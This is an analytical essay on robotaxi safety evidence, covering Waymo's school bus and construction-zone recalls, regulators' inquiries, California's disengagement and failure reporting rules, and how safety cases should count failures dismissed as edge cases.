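When a company says it has fixed a failure, outsiders usually have to take its word. They can check more when the product is a car, because US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA and describe the remedy. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can usually remedy a defect by sending them new software, so a recall doesn't mean taking the cars off the road. There is a fairly full public record of its attempts to stop them passing school buses.

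Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus flashes red lights and usually swings out a stop sign. Anyone who drives in a city on school mornings will meet one regularly.

### The school buses, September 2025 to November 2026

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

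Waymo explained the cause in its recall report of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo's engineers found this in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November.

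The Austin Independent School District in Texas has cameras on all 519 of its buses and was counting violations itself. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had occurred since then, and demanded that Waymo stop driving during the morning and afternoon school runs. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after the rollout finished.

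In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents from the district's letter and asked whether Waymo planned a recall. Waymo announced one on 5 December but declined to suspend service. Early that month the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 in all.

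One of these, on 12 January 2026, went wrong in a different way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the bus had stopped on a five-lane street in clear daylight with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo sent "is this a school bus with active signals?" to its remote staff, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed in all, and none crashed.

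On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 of the cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports, quoting the agency's notice, that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA kept the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

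### What "a majority" can show

The incidents after 17 November show that the update didn't end the failure, but it may still have made it less frequent. About nine school weeks passed between the arrival of the faulty release and the end of the rollout, and about 36 more passed before the recall query. If the weekly number of incidents had stayed the same, 80% would have come after the fix. If the "majority" that came after the fix was 60%, the weekly number fell by more than 60%, but if it was 95%, the number rose nearly fivefold.

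Waymo's statement about citations complicates this. If the incidents stopped in March, when the citations did, then all the incidents after the November update happened within about 14 school weeks. At an unchanged weekly rate, 61% of the total would fall in those weeks. So "a majority" is roughly what we would expect if the November update had done nothing and a later change had worked. But a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket, so incidents may have continued after March, and NHTSA may have stopped counting well before November 2026.

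The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, and it counted five more in the roughly six school weeks between then and mid-January. If the first 19 all came after the faulty release reached the cars in mid-September, the rate fell from about two a week to a little under one. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of almost 90% to a rise of about 10%. The update probably helped, but there were too few incidents to be sure.

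Waymo and the district were also counting different things. In the recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the last on 14 November, so it evidently didn't attribute the later violations in Austin to the same cause. That may be correct, since Waymo could have fully repaired one cause while its cars kept passing buses for other reasons. But the danger to a child crossing the road is the same whatever the cause, so a company that says "we fixed it" should specify whether it fixed the defect or the behaviour.

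### Why it kept happening

Any incident sounds unusual when described in enough detail. In Atlanta the car came from a side street, and in January it passed the bus because of an answer from an office more than a thousand miles away. Either way, the car should have stayed where it was until the bus put its signals away. NHTSA applied a similar standard to Waymo in 2024, when it was investigating collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid" (Carrier Management, 2024).

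The cars may have had too little data on stopped school buses, especially buses of different makes and unusual street layouts. If so, the parking-lot tests make some sense. But a lack of data probably wasn't the main cause, because by Waymo's own account the trouble began with a software change, and the cars hadn't lost any data. A parking lot is also a poor place to reproduce a fault that depends on the car predicting that it is in another vehicle's way.

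Another possibility is a flaw that more pictures of buses would not fix. By Waymo's account, the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus and then gave priority to something else. Waymo described a different failure in similar words in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed in July 2026, which says cars drove into freeway construction zones partly because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If the software is weak at ranking competing requirements, correcting how it ranks stopping for buses would leave its other rankings unchanged. This is only a hypothesis, since similar phrases in two recall reports may describe quite different code.

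Human error at least partly explains the 12 January incident. The car had stopped correctly, although one could fairly question why it needed help with a bus with flashing lights in broad daylight.

Finally, the fleet grew. NHTSA estimated it at 2,000 cars in October 2025, and by the first half of 2026 Waymo was driving nearly four million miles a week, about twice as far as before. More cars will meet more buses, so incidents can rise even while the cars improve. But fleet growth doesn't explain why a car passes a bus when it meets one, and it also puts more children near these cars.

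All four explanations could be true of different incidents. They predict different patterns in Waymo's records:

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too little data | Errors cluster around unfamiliar buses, streets or cities, and training reduces them even on buses left out of it |
| Wrong ranking of duties | The car detects the bus and its signals, then drives on to make way for something else, whatever the type of bus |
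| Human error in remote assistance | The car stops and sends a question, and a wrong answer comes before the violation |
| More exposure | Violations per stopped bus stay level or fall while the number of buses met goes up |

NHTSA asked for most of this evidence on 3 December 2025. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version it was running at each incident and when it had requested remote help. The agency also asked for video and a short explanation of each decision. NHTSA could use these answers to calculate violations per encounter for each version, which would be far more informative than a majority of an undisclosed total. Waymo could also replay the old incidents in simulation with the new software. If the new version waits in the incidents from before November but drives on in the later ones, the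 later ones have another cause.

### Asking a person

Remote assistance is a common answer to edge cases. When the car's software has low confidence about what is ahead, the car stops and sends a question, with pictures, to a person who can probably recognise what they show. This is sensible because the company can't foresee everything a car will meet, such as a disco ball or a jet fighter. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help and the person answers correctly.

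Let u be the share of stopped buses at which the car asks, e the chance that the agent's answer wrongly sends it past, and c the chance that the car goes wrong when it doesn't ask. The share of stopped buses that it illegally passes is

v = u × e + (1 − u) × c.

Suppose the car refers 10% of buses to agents, who get 1% of those wrong, and the car gets 0.1% of the rest wrong. The violation rate v is then 0.19%, or about one bus in 530. Agents cause just over half of the violations, so perfecting the software on the buses it handles alone would remove less than half of them. Referring more buses to agents as a precaution would increase violations if the agents were less reliable than the car on those additional buses.

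Waymo might reduce e by having a second person confirm any answer that sends a car past a bus. If two agents each made a mistake one time in 100 and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong one time in 10,000. But they would be looking at the same pictures, so their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. The second check would also take time, and Waymo's staff already couldn't keep up during the San Francisco power cut. A car that waits too long behind a school bus does little harm, though, so there is a good case for accepting the delay here.

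Asking for help does nothing for a car that drives confidently into the wrong place, which is what happened on the freeways.

### Construction zones, closed lanes and police officers

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first of these failures, which led to a recall in June 2026. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one.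 Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the next set of recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of recurring incursions into construction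 zones. The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. The first covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The second covers intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

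As with the buses, the regulator and the company classified the failures differently. The DMV grouped them by what happened on the road, and by that measure the problem recurred after the operational changes in April and again after the software update in June. Waymo filed a new recall with a new description, which suggests that it sees a separate defect. The June update may well have removed the specific weakness it targeted, but the DMV's grouping is better for the people working behind the cones.

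News reports give two figures for the size of the November recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 cars, with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, mentions a report of 3,871. Somebody probably carried that number over from the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips. The fleet was also growing between June and November, so the difference of 617 isn't simply the number of sixth-generation cars. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, seems to use the older figure too, describing the 2,895 cars in the school bus query as nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns. That is right for a fleet of 3,871, but for a fleet of 4,488 it would be 65%.

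### "Unusual circumstances"

According to Claims Journal, Waymo said the closed-lane recall stems from unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. Both Claims Journal and The Machine Record paraphrase this statement, so "unusual circumstances" may not be Waymo's exact wording. The part that Claims Journal quotes directly is about strengthening how the cars navigate closed lanes. Neither that quote nor the phrase "under certain circumstances", which Waymo used in the June report, describes the problem as rare.

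If Waymo did call the circumstances unusual, it was partly right. Closed lanes are common on American freeways, and eleven incidents in under six weeks is a lot for a failure that Waymo had tried to fix in June. But the 13 events listed in Waymo's June report happened on only three days, and at least six of the eleven autumn incidents happened on two. The cars presumably drove past many closures without trouble, and then several of them made the same mistake on the same day. That pattern fits a problem that arises at few closures but affects any car that reaches one of them, because all the cars run the same software. If so, "unusual" would fairly describe the closures but mislead people about how many cars would end up among the construction workers.

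### Waymo's defence

Waymo reported no collisions connected with either the school bus defect or the closed lanes. Its school bus report added that a car's systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while it passed a bus. This evidence is relevant, since a car that passes a bus at low speed while detecting and avoiding children is less dangerous than a distracted driver doing the same, but it is limited. Even if none of the 24 violations in Austin led to a collision, the true chance of one could be as high as 12% per violation, at 95% confidence. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one Austin incident the car drove on while a student was crossing the street. A Waymo also struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but regulators are investigating that separately.

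Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company also believes the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That is quite possible, because people are bad at this. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or nearly 200 in a school week. In the six or so school weeks after 20 November, Waymo's five violations would have been about 0.4% of the total. Its cars therefore did better than the average driver if they made up more than 0.4% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not include them.

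Twenty-four violations would be scandalous for one driver, though no one person drives as much as Waymo's fleet. It is probably better to ask whether the cars stopped making the mistake once the company knew about it, because correcting every car at once is supposed to be an advantage of this technology. The district's transport director credits part of the fall in violations, from at least 10,000 a year, to fewer repeat offenders, which suggests that people often change their behaviour after a ticket.

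According to Quartz (2026), Waymo describes recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety, and has emphasised that a voluntary software recall commits it to deploying a fix and doesn't ground the fleet. Waymo has a good case. It found the cause of the school bus defect within weeks and, by its own account, repaired it before filing the recall. A company that filed no recalls might just be looking less carefully. But a recall is only evidence that the company found a defect and acted on it. NHTSA opened its query to find out whether the remedy worked.

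Waymo was also selective about when to limit its service. After the freeway incidents, it took its cars off freeways until it understood the problem, which removed the risk there whatever the cause was. Austin asked for a similar halt during school runs, and Waymo refused. Waymo would have lost part of the morning and evening rush, but the halt would have protected children in the weeks when nobody could yet tell whether the update had worked.

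### Fly, fix, fly

Koopman criticises this way of making a system safe as "fly-fix-fly", an aviation phrase for flying an aircraft until something goes wrong, repairing it and flying again. One objection is that every fix changes the system, so the miles driven before it tested a slightly different version. A fix may also introduce new faults. And it proves little unless the engineers found the real cause, since the failure may not recur for a while just by chance.

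The school bus episode illustrates the first two points. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the release that made its cars drive past school buses is dated 20 August, so those miles could not have revealed a fault that did not yet exist. The features for making way for priority vehicles were already in the software, but they did not cause this behaviour until Waymo changed the part that predicts what others will do. Testing each part by itself might therefore not have revealed the problem.

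Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a repaired car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. If it changes the relevant software halfway through, it has to start the count again or argue that the change couldn't have affected how the car behaves around buses. That argument is often reasonable, but someone would presumably have made it about the August release too.

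Miles driven before a software update are still evidence about whatever the update didn't change. Discounting them entirely would make all experience worthless, because companies update their software constantly. Waymo's crash record covers many versions. It can't show that the latest one is safe, but it is good evidence that the company's way of building, testing and correcting its software has so far produced cars that injure few people. Aviation became very safe partly through investigating crashes and fixing their causes.

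Aviation investigators also ask why nobody caught the fault before take-off. In the recall report, Waymo explained what the August release did to its cars and how it changed the software afterwards, but not why its tests before that release had not caught cars stopping for a school bus and then driving on.

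## What California's disengagement reports counted

From 2014 to 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report disengagements to the state, even when nobody was hurt. The last premise of the edge-case argument is that people judging a system may leave certain failures out of the evidence. For these reports, the company running the test usually decided after each event whether to leave it out.

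### Who decided what to report

The California regulation *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, which first took effect in September 2014, covered only those deactivations of autonomous mode that followed a detected failure of the technology or in which safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies filed a report once a year, giving the type of road for each disengagement, who or what initiated it, and the cause in plain language. They also reported how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

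Suppose a test driver brakes because a cyclist ahead is wobbling. The car may have been about to slow down anyway, so the company has to decide whether safety required the takeover. It can simulate the event without the driver's action and see whether the car hits the cyclist. That is a sensible way to learn from a takeover, but the result depends on how the simulated cyclist behaves, and the company wrote the simulation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles evidently saw this problem. Its *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of new rules, preserves an abandoned plan to make companies report disengagements "irrespective of the results of simulations".

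The California DMV has described the old disengagement category inconsistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the regulation's wording. If the DMV could read the rule that broadly, different companies probably read it differently too.

### How companies described causes

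The old rule listed weather, road surface, traffic, construction, emergencies and collisions as examples of causes to describe. None of these is something the car failed to do. Suppose a car doesn't detect a cyclist against a low sun. One company might write "sun glare" and another "software did not detect cyclist". Both descriptions are true and in plain language, but only the second includes what the car couldn't do. Giving only the triggering condition makes the event sound like bad luck.

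The same sorting works for the categories in the abandoned plan and for those in California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, the form that replaced the old reports. The table omits collisions because they are outcomes.

| Categories | Something outside the car | A failed function |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Weather, road surface, traffic, construction, emergencies | None |
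| Abandoned plan | Weather, lighting, traffic, obstructions, pedestrians, cyclists, animals | Perception, prediction, motion planning, mapping, hardware, vehicle control |
| New form | Weather, road surface or traffic, construction, other road users, other emergencies | Software, hardware, loss of communication |

The abandoned plan would have given engineers the most information. It would have distinguished failing to see a cyclist from seeing the cyclist but predicting the wrong path, and it would have recorded which software version was running. The new form has a single code for software, although companies can enter several codes and must also describe the causes in plain language.

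Researchers who used the old reports had to make up their own categories. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched crash records with the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019, and sorted the causes by hand because the state required no uniform terms. It put 19 (46%) of the disengagements followed by a crash under "operator precaution". That label gives the driver's motive but not what the driver saw or whether the car was handling the situation. Some disengagements mentioned in crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports. Companies may have judged that they didn't meet the definition, or forgotten to report them.

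### One car, five scores

People usually summarised the reports as miles per disengagement, which depends heavily on what counts. Suppose a car drives 100,000 test miles and leaves autonomous mode 250 times:

- 100 times because a planned test ended or the car reached the edge of its area;
- 120 times because the driver was being careful, when the car would have coped;
- 20 times because the car misread the scene and the driver had to act, though nothing had broken;
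- 10 times because a component or program malfunctioned.

Suppose also that simulation predicts a crash in five of the last 30 cases.

| What the company counts | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Every deactivation | 250 | 400 |
| All except planned ones | 150 | 667 |
| Malfunctions and takeovers that safety required | 30 | 3,333 |
| Malfunctions only | 10 | 10,000 |
| Only cases where simulation predicts a crash | 5 | 20,000 |

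For the same car and the same driving, the best score is 50 times the worst, depending on which disengagements are counted. A company that stopped counting the times its drivers took over as a precaution would appear to have improved fivefold in a year.

The takeover rate also depends on where a car drives. Suppose another car needs one takeover per 500 miles in the city and one per 10,000 miles on freeways. If it splits 100,000 miles equally between them, it will have 105 takeovers, or one per 952 miles. If it does 90% of its driving on freeways, it will have 29, or one per 3,448 miles. Outsiders couldn't correct for this, because companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven.

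### What researchers and companies made of the numbers

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers whether a disengagement rate could serve as evidence of safety. The lowest rate any manufacturer achieved in California in 2019 was 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. Rates were falling, but it would have been hard for a regulator to set a meaningful target based on how often human drivers crash. Besides the missing information about roads, the technology changed from year to year and even within a year, and companies could change the threshold at which a car hands over control. A car that hands over control only when its uncertainty is very high will disengage less often than one with a lower threshold, and may be more dangerous.

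According to the review in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), one analysis of reports up to November 2018 found that automatic disengagements tended to decrease as companies gained experience. Another found that the rate of manual disengagements remained high, which the review presents as a sign that people still didn't trust the cars. That is plausible, but the manual rate could also have stayed high because companies moved their cars to harder streets as the cars improved.

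The companies' main objection was that test drivers often take over for discretionary or routine reasons, so a takeover doesn't necessarily mean the car has failed. They were right that the measure could make cautious companies look worse. If the safety driver in Tempe had been watching the road and braked in time to save Elaine Herzberg, California's rule would have counted that as a disengagement. A company could have improved its score by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would have been dangerous.

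This is a good argument against ranking companies by miles per disengagement, but a weaker one against collecting records of disengagements. A list of takeovers in which cars misread cyclists would be useful even if nobody calculated a rate from it.

### The last report

In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (20 February 2026), the California DMV announced the last annual report under the old rule. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025. The department said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

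By then, the reports also left out much of the state's driverless driving, including the service most riders used, because companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. Much of that was presumably under its deployment permit.

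### What replaced them

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives the same day as their effective date. The department dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and mileage. The late draft delays these reports until 120 days after the rules take effect, which was 26 August. Police can also issue notices of traffic violations, starting on 1 July according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), though the Assembly's paper gives 1 January.

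The hard-braking rule leaves companies the least discretion. They must report when a test car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (nearly 7 mph). The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, where the department considers unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision. The old reports would often have missed such braking because no driver needed to take over. Sudden braking matters because rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the department from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the Assembly. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study in which the most representative crash pattern was a self-driving car stopping suddenly and another vehicle hitting it.

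A fixed threshold can't separate necessary braking from unnecessary braking, because a hard stop for a child counts the same as a hard stop for a shadow. Companies must state what kind of object triggered the braking, but they report what the software recognised, so they may report a plastic bag as a pedestrian if the car mistook it for one. A car that fails to notice someone and never brakes produces no braking report. Companies could also reduce their count by making cars brake more gently, and Uber's decision to delay braking out of worry about false alarms shows how dangerous that can be.

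The immobilisation reports fill a gap because they cover commercial service, and the department had previously learned of stalled cars from social media and the news. But a driverless car counts as immobilised only if it stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and somebody has to retrieve or drive it. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the Assembly. A car that waited ten minutes for remote staff to answer a question and then drove on by itself would apparently not count. Under the late draft, companies would also report whether any of their other cars were stuck within 50 metres of an immobilised car, which should help to reveal failures that affect many cars at once.

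Notices of violations let someone outside the company decide what to record, as Austin's school district did with its bus cameras. A company must pass a notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority. But police will see only a small part of what the cars do, and according to the Assembly's paper, the rules specify no penalty for a notice.

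### When the car misreads the scene but nothing is broken

The new category of system failure is the closest replacement for the old disengagement. A company must report a takeover if the test driver was responding to a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". The definition comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that defines terms for automated driving. The standard's examples are all parts that have stopped working: a failed camera, a failed radar sensor, a burst tyre and a failed computing module.

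Suppose a near miss like the Tempe crash happened in California under the new rules, with the safety driver braking in time. Nothing in Uber's car had broken. The software discarded Herzberg's past positions whenever it reclassified her, as its designers had built it to do. The takeover would have counted under the old rule because safety required it, but now the company could argue that there was no malfunction and therefore no system failure. It would file no crash report, and no braking report either, because the driver had braked rather than the automated system. The department might never learn of the event unless a police officer happened to see it.

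Other evidence suggests that such a takeover does count. SAE International excludes momentary lapses caused by design limitations only for simpler driver-assistance features, which suggests that similar lapses by a self-driving system might qualify. California added that system failures include situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". The new form also lists the actions of other road users as a possible cause, which would be odd if only broken parts counted. This evidence is inconclusive, because weather can also cause a fault by blinding a camera, and "degraded" could refer to the kinds of fault in the standard's examples.

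The words "on a sustained basis" make the decision harder. A car that misreads one odd shadow may have had a momentary lapse, but software that loses track of anyone it reclassifies has a lasting weakness. The company has to judge whether a failure was isolated in time for a monthly report. If it wrongly treats each misreading as a one-off, it will report none of them, and the department won't see the pattern that would have exposed the mistake.

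The department can demand more information about an incident only if it knows the incident happened. It could reduce this problem by publishing examples of misreadings that count as system failures, and by asking each company how many takeovers each month it decided not to report as system failures. That number would be a poor basis for ranking companies, for the same reasons that miles per disengagement was, but it would show how much each company was leaving out.

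## How a safety case should treat a failure called an edge case

A company testing in California can leave a takeover out of its reports without explaining why. A safety case should make that harder, because the company has to set out its reasoning as well as its numbers. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars are acceptably safe around pedestrians in Phoenix. It might argue that the cars detect pedestrians and brake in time for anyone they detect. Its evidence of detection might be test results from 100,000 labelled images.

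A score of 99.9% on those images supports the claim only if the images resemble the streets of Phoenix, and the argument has to explain why they do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise an AI safety case template for skipping this step. The template puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. When a failure turns up, readers of such a safety case can't tell which part of the reasoning it damages.

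UL 4600 is an American safety standard for self-driving cars and similar products. Koopman and Kane (2021) explain in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* that under this standard, anything related to safety is part of the safety case. Leaving a failure out therefore amounts to claiming that it is unrelated to safety.

### Where the label can enter

Suppose one of the company's cars hits a pedestrian in a dust storm, and the company calls the collision an edge case. The company might narrow the operational design domain, so that its claim covers Phoenix except during dust storms. That is reasonable if the cars can detect a coming storm and get off the road in time. If they can't, they will still sometimes drive in dust storms, despite the exclusion.

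The company might instead keep driving in dust storms and accept the danger as residual risk. Feakins and colleagues explain that somebody has to own such a risk and decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In Britain the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop reducing the risk when the cost of further work would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Calling the failure an "edge case" doesn't help the owner decide, because the decision depends on how often the cars get caught in storms, how badly people get hurt, and what a better sensor would cost.

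Finally, the company might drop the collision from the record. The safety case would then look the same as it did before, and a reader could not tell that anything had happened.

### What dropping a failure saves

The saving is easy to calculate when the evidence consists of miles driven. Let m be the average distance between failures that a company wants to demonstrate, and r the number of failures it has seen. In *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black give the distance it has to drive as

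T = χ²(confidence, 2r + 2) × m / 2.

Here χ² is a value from the chi-square distribution with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom, and statistics software can look it up. The formula is simpler when there are no failures. If the true average is m, the chance of driving T miles without a failure is e^(−T/m). That chance falls to 5% when T is about three times m, so a company that drives that far without a failure can be 95% confident that its average is above m.

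Koopman, Kane and Black set m at 85 million miles, the average distance per road death in the United States in 2016. The last column of the table uses the same formula.

| Deaths counted | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after only 255 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 million | 95% |
| 1 | 403 million | 80% |
| 2 | 535 million | 58% |

A company that excludes its one observed death from the count appears to need 148 million fewer miles of driving as evidence. Even at its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would take about nine months to drive that far.

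Dropping failures also makes it easier for a dangerous car to pass. A car that only just matches the human average has a 5% chance of passing the test at 255 million miles. That chance rises to 20% if the company may drop one death from the count, and to 42% if it may drop two. If the company may drop every death it can explain away, any car could pass.

Narrowing the domain can have the same effect. Suppose the fleet has driven 300 million miles, 2 million of them in dust storms, and its only fatal crash happened in one of those storms. After excluding dust storms, the company has 298 million miles without a death and passes. But it drew the boundary after seeing where the failure fell. Every failure has some unusual feature, so a company that can choose which feature to exclude afterwards can always get back to zero deaths while giving up hardly any miles. A fairer test would count only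 miles driven inside the new boundary after the company announced it.

If the company leaves out the death because it has fixed the defect, it also has to reconsider the miles the car drove before the fix, for the same reasons that apply to fly-fix-fly.

The safety case must also count deaths the same way the benchmark does. The human figure of 85 million miles includes deaths in which the driver did nothing wrong. A company could reasonably exclude a death caused by a speeding car hitting its robotaxi at a red light, but only if it also excluded such deaths from the human figure.

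### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that failures are random and independent and occur at a constant average rate, that the test miles resemble future driving, and that nobody changes the car. Koopman, Kane and Black especially doubt that failures are independent, because one trigger can affect a whole fleet at once. The San Francisco power cut was such a trigger. Their own examples include the change to daylight saving time and a coordinated attack on a security flaw.

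In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that people expect of aircraft controls. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for three billion hours without a failure. With 1,000 copies running day and night, that would take more than 340 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. If someone starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

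t / (t + s).

After 255 million miles without a death, the chance of another 255 million without one would be only 50%. Anyone who wants to be more confident than that needs other evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

These objections are somewhat weaker now for robotaxis, because matching human drivers is a much lower bar than one failure in a billion hours, and Waymo's cars have already driven more than 255 million miles without a human driver. The harder condition to meet now is keeping the car the same over that distance. Even at its current pace, Waymo would take about 15 months to drive 255 million miles, and it updates its software far more often than that.

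### Failures that never get counted

The formula is also useless if failures are left out of the count. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) collects faulty arguments from numerous safety cases. One of them, described on Koopman's blog as the "discounted failure" pitfall, is to ignore a system's failures on the grounds that it has never failed, and then to argue that it is safe for the same reason.

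This can happen without any dishonesty. Reporting a fault takes time, and people see little reason to do it when a backup has prevented any harm. The danger comes when somebody removes the backup because the record shows few faults. Koopman cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its makers had replaced the hardware interlocks of earlier models with software. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it counted only the dangerous answers that got past its filter, found almost none, and concluded that it didn't need the filter.

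Companies sometimes have an incentive to undercount failures. A company that measures its progress by the fall in disengagements has a reason to classify fewer events as disengagements, and a manufacturer may prefer to blame the driver. Koopman describes how a component can become "unsafe by induction". Each time something goes wrong, investigators decide that the component was not at fault, then cite its clean record in the next investigation. An unsafe component would end up with the same clean record as a safe one, so the record is no evidence of whether the component is safe.

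People make a related mistake before any failure occurs when they dismiss a hazard as "unrealistic" without data. Koopman's example is lightning striking a moving car, which does happen. Engineers needn't build a car that drives on normally after a strike, but they must include the strike in their risk analysis. Google's spokesperson similarly dismissed manipulated AI Overviews as "unrealistic searches", and Google presumably had the search logs to check.

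### Keeping the doubts in the safety case

In Assurance 2.0, an approach that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2020, people write their doubts, called defeaters, into the safety case next to the claims. The company must either answer each defeater with further argument and evidence or record it as unresolved and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

One failure can produce several defeaters. If a car misses the child in the yellow raincoat, that is a reason to doubt that it detects pedestrians in the rain, that the test images were a fair sample of the streets, and that the company searched thoroughly for hazards. Retraining the car on pictures of raincoats addresses only the first doubt. The company may still reply that the failure was an edge case, but in this format that reply is another claim, which needs its own evidence and can have its own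 defeaters.

ISO 21448, the standard that separates triggering conditions from functional insufficiencies, deals with the same problem by sorting scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. The aim is to make both hazardous areas acceptably small. Before Koopman's team tested its perception software, a road worker in a yellow jacket was an unknown hazardous scenario. The test made the scenario known, and a good repair would make it no longer hazardous.

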